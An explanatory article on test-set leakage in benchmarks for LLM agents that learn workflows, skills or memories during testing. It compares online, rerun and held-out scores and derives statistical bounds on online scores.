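# Test-set leakage in the evaluation of agents that learn skills and memories online

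## How an agent learns while it is being tested

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, a system that reads and writes text, to carry out tasks by acting and observing the results. On a web task, for example, the model receives an instruction and a text description of a page, then writes one action, such as clicking a link or typing into a search box. The surrounding program, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the agent harness, performs the action and shows the model the resulting page. This repeats until the model stops or reaches the step limit. The record of the pages and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory.

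Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Each task has an instruction and a test of success, and the code that applies the test is called the grader. WebArena, a benchmark used in much of the work on agents that learn during testing, has 812 tasks on five simulated websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a map. According to Anthropic, WebArena's grader checks the address and state of the final page. For tasks that change data, it also checks the site's stored data, for instance to confirm that the shop recorded an order. Each task ends in a pass or a fail, and the score is the percentage of passes.

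An agent with a memory stores something from one task, such as a note, a routine or a piece of code, and uses it on later tasks. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. The agent learns only in the sense that its harness gives the model more text or more actions to choose from on task 300 than on task 1. Many of these agents build their memory from the same benchmark tasks used to score them, which complicates evaluation.

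### The loop in Agent Workflow Memory

For web agents, learning during a test goes back to *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024). Its system, AWM, stores workflows, which are written step-by-step routines that the model extracts from past attempts and later reads as guidance. In online mode, AWM needs only the test queries, which it takes one at a time.

1. The agent attempts query *t* with whatever its memory holds at that point. Before the first query, that is only the documentation of built-in actions such as click and type.
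2. A language model acting as judge reads the instruction and the trajectory and decides whether the attempt succeeded.
3. If the verdict is success, a model extracts one or more workflows from the trajectory. If it is failure, the memory stays as it was.
4. The harness adds the new workflows to the memory.
5. The agent moves on to query *t* + 1.

After the last query, the researchers average the official pass/fail results over all of them.

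On the map site, the agent's first few queries ask it to look up places, and from these it extracts a workflow called "find a place by its name". Later, a query asks for a place's zip code. The agent follows the stored workflow for the first steps, then works out the rest itself. The judge accepts the attempt, and the agent adds a longer workflow to its memory, "get the zip code of a place", which it can use for the next zip-code query.

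A workflow has a one-line description of its purpose followed by its steps, each of which gives the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. The model is prompted to extract routines smaller than a whole task and to replace particular values with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" becomes a slot for any product name. This is plainly meant to store the method without the answer. Still, the workflows keep many details specific to the site they came from. In one that Wang and colleagues print, for finding travel times on the map, the agent fills element 158 with the starting point and element 163 with the destination, then clicks element 171. Those numbers would be useful only on that page, where they would help a lot with the next query about travel times if the elements are numbered the same way.

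The team also ran AWM separately for each website, so the map site's memory contained only map workflows. Each memory held only about seven workflows by the team's count, and the agent used them on 94 percent of WebArena's test examples.

The judge and the official grader each assess every attempt in this loop. The judge's verdict decides what enters the memory. The official grader's verdict is used only for the published score, so AWM never learns from the benchmark whether it was right. When the judge mistakenly accepts a failed attempt, a bad workflow enters the memory and can affect later queries. When the agent attempts query *t*, the memory includes what was learned from earlier queries but nothing yet from query *t* itself. In this mode, AWM passed 35.5 percent of WebArena's tasks, against 23.5 percent for the best earlier agent that worked without human-written workflows.

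### Offline mode, and why WebArena had none

AWM also has an offline mode, which looks much more like ordinary machine learning. Before testing, the model reads all the training examples for a website in a single prompt and writes a set of workflows. The agent then uses these workflows for every test task, and its memory does not change during the test.

Wang and colleagues did not use this mode on WebArena because the benchmark had no training set and they knew of no other good examples covering the same sites. That left only the test queries to learn from. They could have set aside some of the 812 tasks for training, as a later memory system does. *Mem-π* (2026) follows two earlier projects in using 647 of the tasks for training and 165 for testing. The smaller test set gives noisier results. A success rate near 35 percent has a sampling error of almost four points on 165 tasks and under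 two points on 812.

On a second benchmark, Mind2Web, a training set did exist, and the AWM team could compare the two modes. Mind2Web scores an agent step by step, checking each action against a recorded solution. On new tasks from websites that the training set partly covered, offline memory did slightly better, with 45.1 percent of steps correct against 43.6 for online memory. On websites from entirely new domains the order reversed, 32.6 against 35.5. (MindAct, an earlier agent without workflows, got 18.6 there. Whole tasks are another matter: no version completed even 5 percent of them.)

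The team took the second result as evidence that online AWM generalizes better, but in the new-domain test, the offline memory consisted of workflows picked at random from the training domains, while the online memory came from test queries in the new domain. The 35.5 therefore shows that AWM adapts quickly to an unfamiliar domain once it can practise there. Only the offline figure bears on whether a routine learned in one domain helps in another. The team's own explanation for the online advantage fits this reading. The training examples for Amazon covered buying things, but some of the test examples were about applying for jobs there, a mismatch that workflows from test queries avoid. Learning from test queries is a real benefit when an agent is deployed, but evaluations of how it will perform on tasks it has not practised need to control for it.

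### Programs and strategies in place of workflows

Two systems from 2025 keep the loop but change what goes into the memory. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which stores skills as short Python programs. If the agent has clicked "Marketing" and then "All Reviews" on a shop's administration pages, ASI wraps the two clicks into a function that the agent can later call as a single action. AWM would have given the agent a paragraph to read instead. Some of ASI's functions are general, such as one that searches a shop for any product, while others have the names of one site's links written into them.

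ASI writes skills as programs, which, unlike text, can visibly fail when run. It therefore tests each new skill in a second run of the same query before storing it. The check is strict enough that new programs passed on only 15.6 percent of turns, whereas AWM added workflows on 31.4 percent. Wang and colleagues specify that the agent receives only a sequence of queries, with no demonstrations or ground-truth grades.

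*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) differs more from AWM. It stores strategies, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The model writes up to three strategies after every attempt, including attempts that the judge rejects, and records why the approach worked or what lesson to take from its failure. On the shopping tasks, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, learning from failed attempts as well as successful ones raised the success rate from 46.5 to 49.7 percent. The same change lowered AWM's rate from 44.4 to 42.2 percent, but AWM was not designed to learn from failures.

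In one of the team's examples, a user asks for the date of their first purchase. The agent without memory reports a wrong date from the table of recent orders. The agent with ReasoningBank reads a stored strategy, a hint to go through the complete order history, and finds the right date. The hint contains no date, and it would help with many other questions about old orders.

ReasoningBank also selects what to show the agent. It compares the new query with all earlier ones, using numerical representations of their meaning, and by default retrieves the strategies from the most similar one. Success on the shopping tasks fell from 49.7 percent when it retrieved strategies from one past query to 44.4 percent when it used four. The benefit seems to come mostly from the closest match, so it depends heavily on how similar that match is to the new query. The published score is again the share of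 successes over all test queries. There were 684 of these, because the team left out the map site after technical problems.

All three systems rely on a model's judgment where a training procedure would normally use the true grade. In ReasoningBank, the judge is the same model as the agent. It receives the user's request, the actions, the final page and the agent's reply, but no reference answer. Ouyang and colleagues compared its verdicts on the shopping tasks with the official ones. It was right 72.7 percent of the time, so more than a quarter of the labels going into the memory were wrong. In simulations, the agent's success rate hardly changed as judge accuracy varied between 70 and 90 percent, and true labels gave the best result. The loop evidently works with a mediocre judge, though this finding comes from one system on one website.

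### Three scores from one memory

A memory built this way can produce three different scores, depending on when the agent attempts a task and whether the task was in the stream. *Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the formal definitions. For a test stream of T tasks, Mₜ is the memory just before task xₜ, and Acc(x; M) is the result on task x with memory M, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

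The online score is the average of Acc(xₜ; Mₜ) over the stream. AWM, ASI and ReasoningBank report this score. A rerun score tests the agent on an earlier task using a later memory, so it averages Acc(xₜ; Mₛ) with s greater than t. For the held-out score, the researchers freeze the final memory, so the agent can read it but not change it, and average the results on tasks that were not used to build, edit or choose that memory.

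| Score | Memory in use | Has it learned from the scored task? | What else has it learned from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Still growing | No | All earlier tasks in the stream |
| Rerun | Any later state | Yes | Other tasks in the stream |
| Held-out | Frozen after the stream | No | The whole stream, which excludes the scored tasks |

Suppose a query on the map site asks for a museum's zip code. When the agent first gets this query, its memory may hold "find a place by its name" but nothing about zip codes, and the result counts towards the online score. If the agent gets the query again after the update, its memory contains a workflow extracted from that query, and may also contain the zip code if the extraction was careless. A pass this time belongs in a rerun score. It shows that the memory has kept something usable, but not that the agent can find zip codes in general. Dong and colleagues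 use reruns in this limited way. They subtract the first result from the later one to see whether an update made the experience reusable and whether further updates destroyed it.

For the held-out score, the agent gets a query that was never in the stream. This score comes closest to measuring how much the finished memory helps on new tasks, but its definition allows queries that closely resemble those in the stream. For example, a held-out query could ask for the zip code of a different museum.

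The online score is a valid measure only of the average success of an agent that starts with an empty memory and meets these tasks in this order. It combines early attempts, made with almost no help from memory, with later ones. On the map site, AWM's running average climbed over roughly the first 40 queries and then levelled off. The online score is therefore not an estimate of how good the final memory is, and can overstate or understate it.

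According to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026), accumulating experience over a sequence of tasks is not leakage by itself, since human practitioners gain experience in the same way. It becomes a problem when the agent works through the tasks out of chronological order. Tasks in machine learning engineering often come from public competitions, so the agent may solve an older competition with lessons from a newer one that built on it.

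### Which newer systems still do this

*SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) continues the 2025 systems' practice of learning from test queries. It starts each WebArena site with an empty skill library and fills it from the tasks on which it is scored. Like its predecessors, it hides the true grade from the learner and uses a model's verdict instead. Its main novelty is that the agent looks for a suitable skill at every step, whereas the earlier systems choose once at the start of a task.

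*EvoWeave* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arrangement to four benchmarks. Every run begins with an empty memory and takes the test tasks in the benchmark's release order, and the official score never reaches the memory. On the standard AppWorld test, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, the system averaged 51.9 percent, against 44.9 without memory. The reason for working this way has changed since AWM. ALFWorld, one of the four benchmarks, comes with thousands of training tasks, but the team chose not to build memory from any training data. They wanted every method to learn from the same experience, so that differences in score would come from how each one organizes it. This design is sound for ranking memory systems against each other, but it does not show how any of them would do on tasks outside the stream.

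*One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) studies the task stream itself, using agents that operate graphical interfaces. The learning agent never sees the evaluator, and the paper measures the difference in performance between that agent and a frozen copy of it on the same tasks in the same order. The paper also mentions Darwinian Memory, which goes through the same tasks for several rounds. Its results from the second round on are rerun scores, because it has already attempted those tasks.

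Other recent work supplements the stream with a held-out test. *EvoDisco* (2026) runs the agent through the stream once, with the agent writing to memory after each task, then freezes the memory and scores it on separate tasks. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reserves its held-out tasks before constructing the stream and tests the agent on the same ones at several points, with the memory fixed during each test. The first test comes before any learning, so the change in score from that test measures how much the accumulated experience has added on tasks the agent never practised.

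## When a score from the test stream is a fair estimate

Held-out tasks measure how well an agent's finished memory works on tasks it has never practised, but some users want to know how many tasks the agent will solve while it is still learning. Suppose a company assigns a coding agent to one repository for a year. The agent attempts issues as they arrive, using whatever it has stored from earlier ones, and the company cares how many it resolves in total. The online score measures something very close to that total.

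Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, make this case for agents that stay in one environment. Every task counts towards the agent's performance and supplies experience for later tasks, so the evaluation has to run while the agent learns. They built four streams from existing benchmarks, each confined to one environment, such as 22 issues from the repository of the Python library xarray. The agent made 16 parallel attempts at each task, and the team scored them before anything from them entered the memory. Unlike AWM, the agent then saw the grader's results. With the model's weights fixed and past attempts replayed in the prompt, the best memory policy raised average success from 28.8 to 49.4 percent. In AppWorld, the agent almost stopped looking up how the apps' commands worked as the stream went on. An agent in real use would pick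 up the same knowledge, and a test that wiped its memory after every task would not measure the benefit.

### From forecasting to progressive validation

Statisticians faced the same problem with forecasters who revise their methods as data come in. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, called his approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". In Dawid's *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, the forecaster looks at the values so far, forecasts the next one, observes it, and repeats. At the end, all the forecasts are compared with the outcomes. One of his conditions, "no peeping", is that each forecast comes before its outcome. AWM's online loop meets this condition.

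Peeping makes a method look better than it is. *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of a conference tutorial, calls this effect "substitution bias", and a rerun score has it by design. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest, avoids the direct form of this bias but still lets two observations contribute to each other's forecasts. In a stream, task 5 can help with task 9, but not the reverse.

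Dawid also holds that an assessment should depend only on the forecasts a system made for the outcomes that occurred, not on how it might have behaved with other data. On this view, AWM's 35.5 percent on WebArena is a record of one run and needs no assumptions. But most people who look up a benchmark score want to know how the agent would do on tasks outside the run, and that requires an assumption about where tasks come from.

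*Beating the Hold-Out* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) analyzes the case where examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. In its procedure, called progressive validation, a learning algorithm produces a rule, which is tested on the next example. That example is then added to the training data, and the algorithm runs again. The error estimate is the average over these tests. This makes better use of the data than an ordinary hold-out set, whose examples are used only for testing. In one of the paper's simulations, progressive validation with 15 examples gave both a better rule and a better estimate of its error than an ordinary hold-out did with 19.

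### Deriving the guarantee

Their argument applies to agents with little change. As before, Acc(xₜ; Mₜ) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The true success rate of memory M, written p(M), is the probability that an agent holding M passes a fresh task from the distribution. The derivation assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from this distribution and that, apart from randomness in the model, Mₜ depends only on tasks before xₜ.

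1. Fix everything that happened before task *t*. The memory Mₜ is now settled, while xₜ is still a fresh draw. The expected value of Acc(xₜ; Mₜ) is therefore p(Mₜ).
2. Let Eₜ = Acc(xₜ; Mₜ) − p(Mₜ) be the error of this single test. The errors are not independent, because a lucky pass on task 3 may put a good workflow into the memory and change the success rate on task 4. But whatever the past, Eₜ averages zero and lies in an interval of length 1. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about such variables, then gives E[exp(λEₜ) | past] ≤ exp(λ²/8) for any λ > 0.
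3. Apply this to the last task, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first. The result is E[exp(λ(E₁ + … + E_T))] ≤ exp(λ²T/8).
4. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the errors add up to at least aT is no more than exp(λ²T/8 − λaT). The best choice of λ is 4a, which gives exp(−2a²T). Errors in the other direction have the same bound.
5. Set the total, 2exp(−2a²T), equal to d and solve for a.

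With probability at least 1 − d, the online score lies within √(ln(2/d)/(2T)) of the average of p(M₁), …, p(M_T). For WebArena's 812 tasks and d = 0.05, this margin is 4.8 percentage points. At the same d, it is 10.6 points for a stream of 165 tasks and about 25 points for a stream of 30.

These margins are wide because they have to hold for any success rate. The usual 95 percent interval around a score of 35 percent on 812 tasks is about 3.3 points either way. Learning during the test does not make the estimate less precise. Blum and colleagues get the same bound as for an ordinary hold-out set of the same size. They also prove that the variance of the estimate is no larger than it would be from testing a random mixture of all the successive rules on the same number of new examples.

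### The final memory is untested

The T memories in this average don't include the one left after the last update, which is the memory someone gets if they install the agent after the test. Blum and colleagues avoid this problem by returning a composite rule that picks one of the tested versions at random for each prediction. An agent could do the same by keeping a snapshot of its memory from every point in the stream and loading a random one for each new task, but that would be an odd way to deploy it.

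The gap between an agent's average success rate over the stream and its success rate with the final memory depends partly on the length of the stream. If the success rate climbs steadily from 20 to 50 percent over the first 40 tasks and then stays there, the expected online score is 44 percent on a stream of 100 tasks and just over 49 percent on a stream of 800, although the final memory is equally good in both cases.

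If the learner stabilizes, a long stream makes the difference small. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) notes that the estimate from rolling validation, a close relative of progressive validation, becomes more representative of long-run behaviour as data accumulate. But agent memories don't always stabilize. Dong and colleagues found intermediate memories that did better on held-out tasks than the final one.

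With the small model Qwen3-8B, AWM's running average on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, finished at 51.4 percent, 48.6 points below its peak. The peak must have been 100 percent, which is possible only if the agent had succeeded on every task up to that point. The same model without memory finished at 52.9 percent. Easy tasks at the start of the stream, rather than a faulty memory, could explain much of the fall, so a running average is poor evidence about the memory unless the order of tasks is random.

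### How real benchmarks fit the assumptions

A benchmark is a finite list of tasks that designers wrote or selected, not a random sample of real users' requests. Shuffling the list preserves part of the guarantee. Given everything before task *t*, xₜ is then equally likely to be any task the agent has not yet attempted, so the expected score on xₜ is the success rate of Mₜ on those remaining tasks. The rest of the derivation is unchanged. The online score is therefore a fair estimate of how the growing memory does on the rest of the same list. Extending that estimate to other work requires a judgement that the list resembles that work.

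Many task lists are also divided into groups that differ considerably. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no memory, Ouyang and colleagues measured success rates of 55.7 percent on WebArena's discussion forum, 33.9 percent on its code-hosting site and 10.3 percent on tasks that span several sites. If the harness runs these groups one after another, the running average will rise and fall with their difficulty even if the agent learns nothing. The harness will also test each state of the memory on only one kind of task, whereas a real user may switch between kinds all day.

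AWM gives each site its own memory, which splits one stream into several short ones, each needing its own margin. Ouyang and colleagues' results include 29 multi-site tasks, for which the bound gives a margin of about 25 points. ReasoningBank raises the success rate on these tasks from 10.3 to 13.8 percent, a difference of one task.

If a program generates tasks from a fixed set of templates and the harness shuffles them, each task is still a fair draw from what that program produces. The score is then a fair estimate of performance on more tasks from the same templates, but not on tasks from new ones, because the agent's memory often already contains experience with a scored task's template.

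In some systems, it is less clear whether Mₜ depends only on earlier tasks. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory of strategies and code snippets that a model maintains while it answers a series of questions. In one version, the model reads the new question, retrieves similar past ones and rewrites the memory before it answers, so the memory it uses depends on the scored task. This is harmless because the model sees only the question, which any agent must read, and would do the same with every future question. The rewriting is best treated as part of the attempt. If the model saw the correct answer before responding, that would be leakage.

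In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to streams made from existing benchmarks. They argue that the tasks in such benchmarks are meant to be diverse and independent, so a strong model could do well without learning anything. They designed the tasks in their own benchmark around hidden regularities. In one task, the agent queries a database of product reviews with obscure table names, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. An agent that works this out early needs fewer queries later.

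The results from Mirtaheri and colleagues answer part of this objection. On the xarray issues, which come from an existing benchmark, the best memory policy raised the success rate from 13.4 to 39.4 percent, so there was evidently plenty to learn. On a set of faulty database queries, the success rate was only 32.7 percent with the best policy, against 28.5 percent without memory. Choosing tasks from a single environment seems to supply some of the shared structure that Asawa and colleagues want, but unevenly. It also narrows what the score measures, since success on xarray issues is little evidence of how well an agent would do in another repository.

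### Leakage depends on the claim

Whether a test stream leaks depends on the claim its score is used to support, so the same stored routine can be legitimate experience under one claim and leakage under another. The claim concerns which tasks an agent will face and what related experience it will have had by then. An online score supports the claim if the agent's memory had the same kind of related experience to draw on for the scored tasks. There is leakage when information about a scored task, or a near-duplicate of it, reached the memory before scoring, and the claim is about tasks for which the agent won't have such information.

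The Game of 24, in which a player must combine four given numbers with arithmetic to make 24, is a clear example. Suzgun and colleagues gave GPT-4o a stream of 100 such puzzles. It solved 10 percent with ordinary prompting and 19 percent with the Dynamic Cheatsheet instructions but an empty memory. With the memory on, it found early in the stream that a short Python program could try every combination. It stored the program and reused it on later puzzles, and its online score was 99 percent.

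The score is fair evidence that GPT-4o with this memory system will solve most of a long series of Game of 24 puzzles. No puzzle contributed to its own result, and future puzzles will benefit from the stored program just as the scored ones did. If the 100 puzzles are a fair sample, the bound for T = 100 is 13.6 points, so the average success rate over the run was at least 85 percent. The high score is also due to the memory, since GPT-4o reached 19 percent without it. However, the memory system did not guarantee a high score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the same puzzles and memory system but kept doing the arithmetic by hand and reached 14 percent.

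If the claim is instead that the system makes GPT-4o good at new kinds of puzzle, the same score of 99 percent can greatly overstate its ability. Suppose GPT-4o also solves a new kind of puzzle 19 percent of the time with an empty memory, and the stored program is useless for it. We should expect the agent to succeed about 19 percent of the time when it first meets this puzzle, so the score would be 80 points too high. For this claim, each earlier Game of 24 puzzle counts as a near-duplicate that gave away the method for later ones. The agent might well discover another program after a few attempts at the new puzzle, but a stream of one puzzle type tests that kind of discovery only once.

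Claims between these two extremes are harder to judge, but it helps to test agents at more than one distance from the episodes they learned from. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from five episodes of simulated market trading, froze their memories and tested them on two sets of held-out episodes. The nearer set changed the market's price path and parameters. The more distant set also changed how the agent observed the market or which opponents it faced. Seven of the nine learning methods beat a non-learning baseline on the nearer set. All seven did worse relative to the baseline on the more distant set, and four fell below it. The best method's advantage shrank from 1.60 to 0.54 on the benchmark's own scale.

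For one method the drop was tiny (0.169 to 0.162), so the overall pattern is better supported than any single comparison. The pattern also shows that holding tasks out does not guarantee a fair estimate. Both test sets were properly held out, but a researcher who had only the nearer one could still have overestimated how far the learning would generalize.

### Tuning on the test stream

Researchers can bias a score even when the ordering is correct. Suppose a team runs the whole stream with several prompts, memory-retrieval thresholds, or task orders, and publishes the best result. Within each run, the agent learned only from earlier tasks. But the team used the results on all the tasks to choose the run, so the published agent's behaviour on task 1 depends on what happened on task 812, and the first step of the derivation no longer holds.

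The best score among several versions tends to overstate that version's true success rate, more so with more versions or a shorter stream. If ten versions each have a true success rate of 35 percent and their scores are independent, the best score will be about 2.6 points too high on average with 812 tasks and about 16 points too high with 22. The real inflation is usually smaller because versions that run on the same tasks tend to pass and fail together. A team that fixes K versions in advance can account for the choice by replacing ln(2/d) with ln(2K/d) in the bound. With twenty versions and 812 tasks, this widens the margin from 4.8 to 6.4 points. K must count every version the team tried, including those it dropped early.

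Small choices of this kind are common, and the papers often report them. Suzgun and colleagues considered retrieving five or seven past examples but chose three because the gain from more was insignificant. ReasoningBank scored 49.7 percent on the shopping tasks with the best of the retrieval settings its team compared. If the team used that comparison to choose the setting, some of the score may be luck.

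In a summary chart, Mirtaheri and colleagues plot the best memory policy for each of the four environments, chosen by its score there. Those winning scores average 50.9 percent, while the best single policy scored 49.4 and the average of all four policies was 46.8. Readers who saw only the chart would expect about four points more than a policy picked in advance would have scored on average. The paper also prints every result, so readers can see the effect of the selection.

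Task order also needs care, because a learning agent is much more sensitive to it than a static one. *Evo-Memory* (2025), a benchmark for memories that grow during testing, separately measures how stable performance is across task orders. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that putting related or simple questions early could speed up learning. That is sensible when training an agent, but a deployed agent can't choose the order of its users' requests.

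Scores can vary widely with task order. On simulated laboratory tasks, one of Mirtaheri and colleagues' memory policies averaged 46.1 percent over five random orders, with a standard error of 5.9 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 13 points between runs, compared with less than 2 for the same model without memory. If the runs vary roughly normally, the best of five would beat the mean by 15 points on average. Reporting the mean over several random orders, as this team did, removes the temptation to report only the best run. The equivalent for prompts and thresholds is to choose them on other tasks and keep them fixed once the stream begins.

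### Learning agents on a static leaderboard

Benchmark rankings usually consist mostly of agents that start every task afresh, whereas an agent with a memory may reach its last WebArena task after practising on 811 others on the same five sites. AWM's 12-point lead over the best earlier agent without human-written workflows is a comparison between these two kinds of agent. The lead is a fair estimate for someone choosing an agent to work on those sites for a long time, but it is little guide for someone who needs an agent for a single task on an unfamiliar site, because AWM's memory would be empty.

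Such a ranking can also credit a model with an advantage that belongs to the memory. On the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition, AIME, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored 36.7 percent in Suzgun and colleagues' tests when the memory stayed empty. With a growing memory, Claude reached 50.0 percent. A table that listed this result beside GPT-4o's 36.7 would make Claude look 13 points better at mathematics, although the two models tied under equal conditions. (With the same kind of memory, GPT-4o stayed at 36.7, so Claude did make better use of it. On 30 questions, that is a difference of four answers.)

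A ranking can include both kinds of agent if it says which ones learned, how many tasks they learned from, and what each scored without its memory. Asawa and colleagues publish two numbers for every system. The first, called the gain, is the difference between the system's results with and without accumulated experience, as a share of the possible improvement. The second compares its results with those of a fixed static agent running GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad for its own notes had the sixth-highest gain, 18.2 percent, but on the second measure it got only 3.5 percent of the way from the static agent's score to a perfect score.

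## Repeated attempts and grader feedback

In AWM's loop, the harness scores each task before the memory learns from it, and the agent never sees the grader's verdict. Many evaluations of learning agents drop one of these conditions, and some drop both. An agent may get several tries at a task and receive credit if any of them succeeds, or a harness may run the whole benchmark once to collect workflows and then count only a second pass. Both methods produce a rerun score, whatever the paper calls it. Grader feedback is a separate problem because, even when scoring comes before learning, it gives the agent help that many users could not.

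### What a retry adds

Retrying goes back at least to *Reflexion* (2023). After an attempt, its agent receives a success or failure signal, writes a short text about what went wrong, and reads it on the next attempt. On ALFWorld's household tasks, this beat strong baselines by 22 percentage points over 12 learning steps. *Reflexion* also reports gains of 20 percent on reasoning questions from HotPotQA and up to 11 percent on Python programming tasks from HumanEval. These results are reasonable measures of how well an agent recovers from failure when it can try again, but weak evidence of how well it performs with only one attempt.

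Part of any gain from repeated attempts with grader feedback requires no learning. Suppose an agent passes a task with probability p on every attempt, remembers nothing, and keeps trying until the grader reports a pass. The probability that it passes within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2 and six attempts, that is 74 percent. Real benchmarks contain some tasks that the agent almost always solves and others that it never solves, and retries change little on either kind. If the average probability over all tasks is p, the expected share solved after k attempts can therefore be anywhere from p to 1 − (1 − p)^k.

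In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain from retrying was luck. Their agent writes an initial skill for each task and attempts the task with it. If it fails, it gets up to five rounds to revise the skill and try again, stopping at the first pass. The researchers openly revise and evaluate each skill on the same task because they want skills for repeated use on that task. With GPT-5.5 on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks from various professions, their system SkillPlumber raised the number solved from 35 to 59. Two earlier systems, SkillRevise and CoEvoSkills, each reached 52.

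The team then took the 52 tasks that the initial skills had failed, froze each system's final skills, and ran them three more times.

| Skills | Tasks passed during revision | Average passed per replay |
|---|---|---|
| Initial, unrevised | 0 | 7.0 |
| SkillRevise | 17 | 7.3 |
| CoEvoSkills | 17 | 13.0 |
| SkillPlumber | 24 | 22.0 |

The unrevised skills passed about seven of these tasks on a fresh run, although the team had selected the tasks because those skills failed them. SkillRevise did no better, so its 17 repairs added almost nothing on average. CoEvoSkills also solved 17 tasks during revision but passed many more of them on a fresh run, and SkillPlumber passed nearly all of the tasks it had solved. Even so, with five more runs and no revision, the initial skills passed 48 of the 87 tasks at least once, which accounts for 13 of the 24 extra tasks that SkillPlumber solved.

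A replay separates reliable repairs from lucky ones, but it still gives a rerun score.

### Memento-Skills and its two curves

*Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports both a retry curve and a held-out score. The experiment used 788 training questions and 342 test questions sampled from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-written questions in eight academic subjects. On a training question, the agent selects a skill from its library and answers. A judge model compares the answer with the reference answer. If the answer is wrong, a model reads the attempt and the judge's reasoning, picks out the skill most responsible for the error, and rewrites it or creates a new one. The agent then tries the same question again. The library grew from five basic skills to 235.

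Success on the training questions rose from 30.8 percent in the first round to 54.5 percent after three more rounds. The system scored 38.7 percent on the test questions. A version that could retrieve skills and collect feedback, but not rewrite or create skills, scored 17.9 percent.

The rise on the training questions measures how many known mistakes the agent could correct after a judge with the answer key had examined them. In the published algorithm, the agent retries only the questions it got wrong, so the cumulative success rate can't fall. By the formula above, an agent that learned nothing could finish four attempts anywhere between 30.8 and 77.1 percent, so the 54.5 percent result is not by itself evidence of learning. The judge's reasoning may also mention the right answer, and the rewritten skill may keep it. The rewriter is supposed to keep skills general, but a skill that simply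 stored the answer would do very well on a retry.

The test score measures whether the library helps with new questions, which is what most readers care about. The 20.8-point gap is far larger than the sampling error of either score (under three points), so the ability to rewrite and create skills evidently helped. Zhou and colleagues found that the agent often reused a skill refined on one biology question for unseen biology questions.

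It is harder to tell how much the system gained over an agent without any memory, because the 17.9 was not measured with an empty memory. The full system had already scored 30.8 in its first round of training. That score may be higher because the training questions were easier, because the library started helping during that round, or because the restricted version was unusually weak. If 30.8 is the fairer starting point, the system gained about 8 points on new questions rather than 21.

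On GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that often need web browsing and other tools, success on 100 training questions rose from 65.1 to 91.6 percent with retries. Success on 65 test questions was 66.0 percent, close to the rate of the first attempts in training. The 91.6 percent figure would therefore overstate the system's success rate on new questions by about 26 points. Zhou and colleagues found that the agent never used most of the trained skills during the test, because no test question was similar enough. The full system still beat the restricted version, which scored 52.3 percent, by 13.7 points, or nine questions. A few widely useful skills may have produced that lead, but it is hard to credit it to the library as a whole.

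### The same task with the same files

*EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can write a useful skill from its own completed run. The benchmark has 100 tasks in areas such as coding, data analysis and office work, most with five to ten related sub-problems. The agent first does a task without skills, and the harness grades the result. The same model then reads the grade, the grading criteria and a summary of the run, and writes one or more skills. Finally, the agent repeats the task in a fresh workspace with the same files and the new skills.

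This design repeats a task and provides grader feedback, so improvement should be about as easy as possible. Peng and colleagues state in their limitations section that the results are not evidence of generalization to new tasks.

Scores didn't reliably rise even under these conditions. In nanobot, one of the two agent programs in the study, MiniMax-M2.7 improved from 91.0 to 94.5 percent, GPT-5.4 stayed at about 96, Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 56.5 to 54.3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 77.8 to 1.0. DeepSeek had written no skills at this stage, so its second run should have resembled the first. Its collapse more likely came from a failure in the procedure than from the agent following bad advice. The two collapses in the other program, OpenClaw, also occurred without new skills.

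Small gains are also difficult to interpret. Peng and colleagues gave the agent an empty skill on four tasks, and its score rose from 54.2 to 74.1 percent. Real skills, written before the agent had attempted the task, raised it to only 58.3 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, and Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a diagnostic check rather than a result. Still, it suggests that a change of prompt plus ordinary variation between runs can look like learning.

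### Which of ASI's attempts counts

ASI also runs some queries twice, to check its new Python skills. After the judge accepts an attempt, a model rewrites the steps so that they call the new functions. Wang and colleagues delete any steps after the last function call, because the rewritten steps could otherwise end by sending the user the answer found on the first attempt, and a broken function would appear to work. The harness executes the remaining steps, and the agent completes the task from there. ASI keeps the functions if the judge accepts the second attempt, the agent has called at least one of them, and every call has changed the page.

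The paper reports ASI's 40.4 percent as an average over WebArena's tasks but does not specify whether each task's result comes from the original attempt or the verification run. If it comes from the original attempt, 40.4 percent is an ordinary online score, because verification affects only later tasks. If the verification result replaces the original, part of the score comes from reruns.

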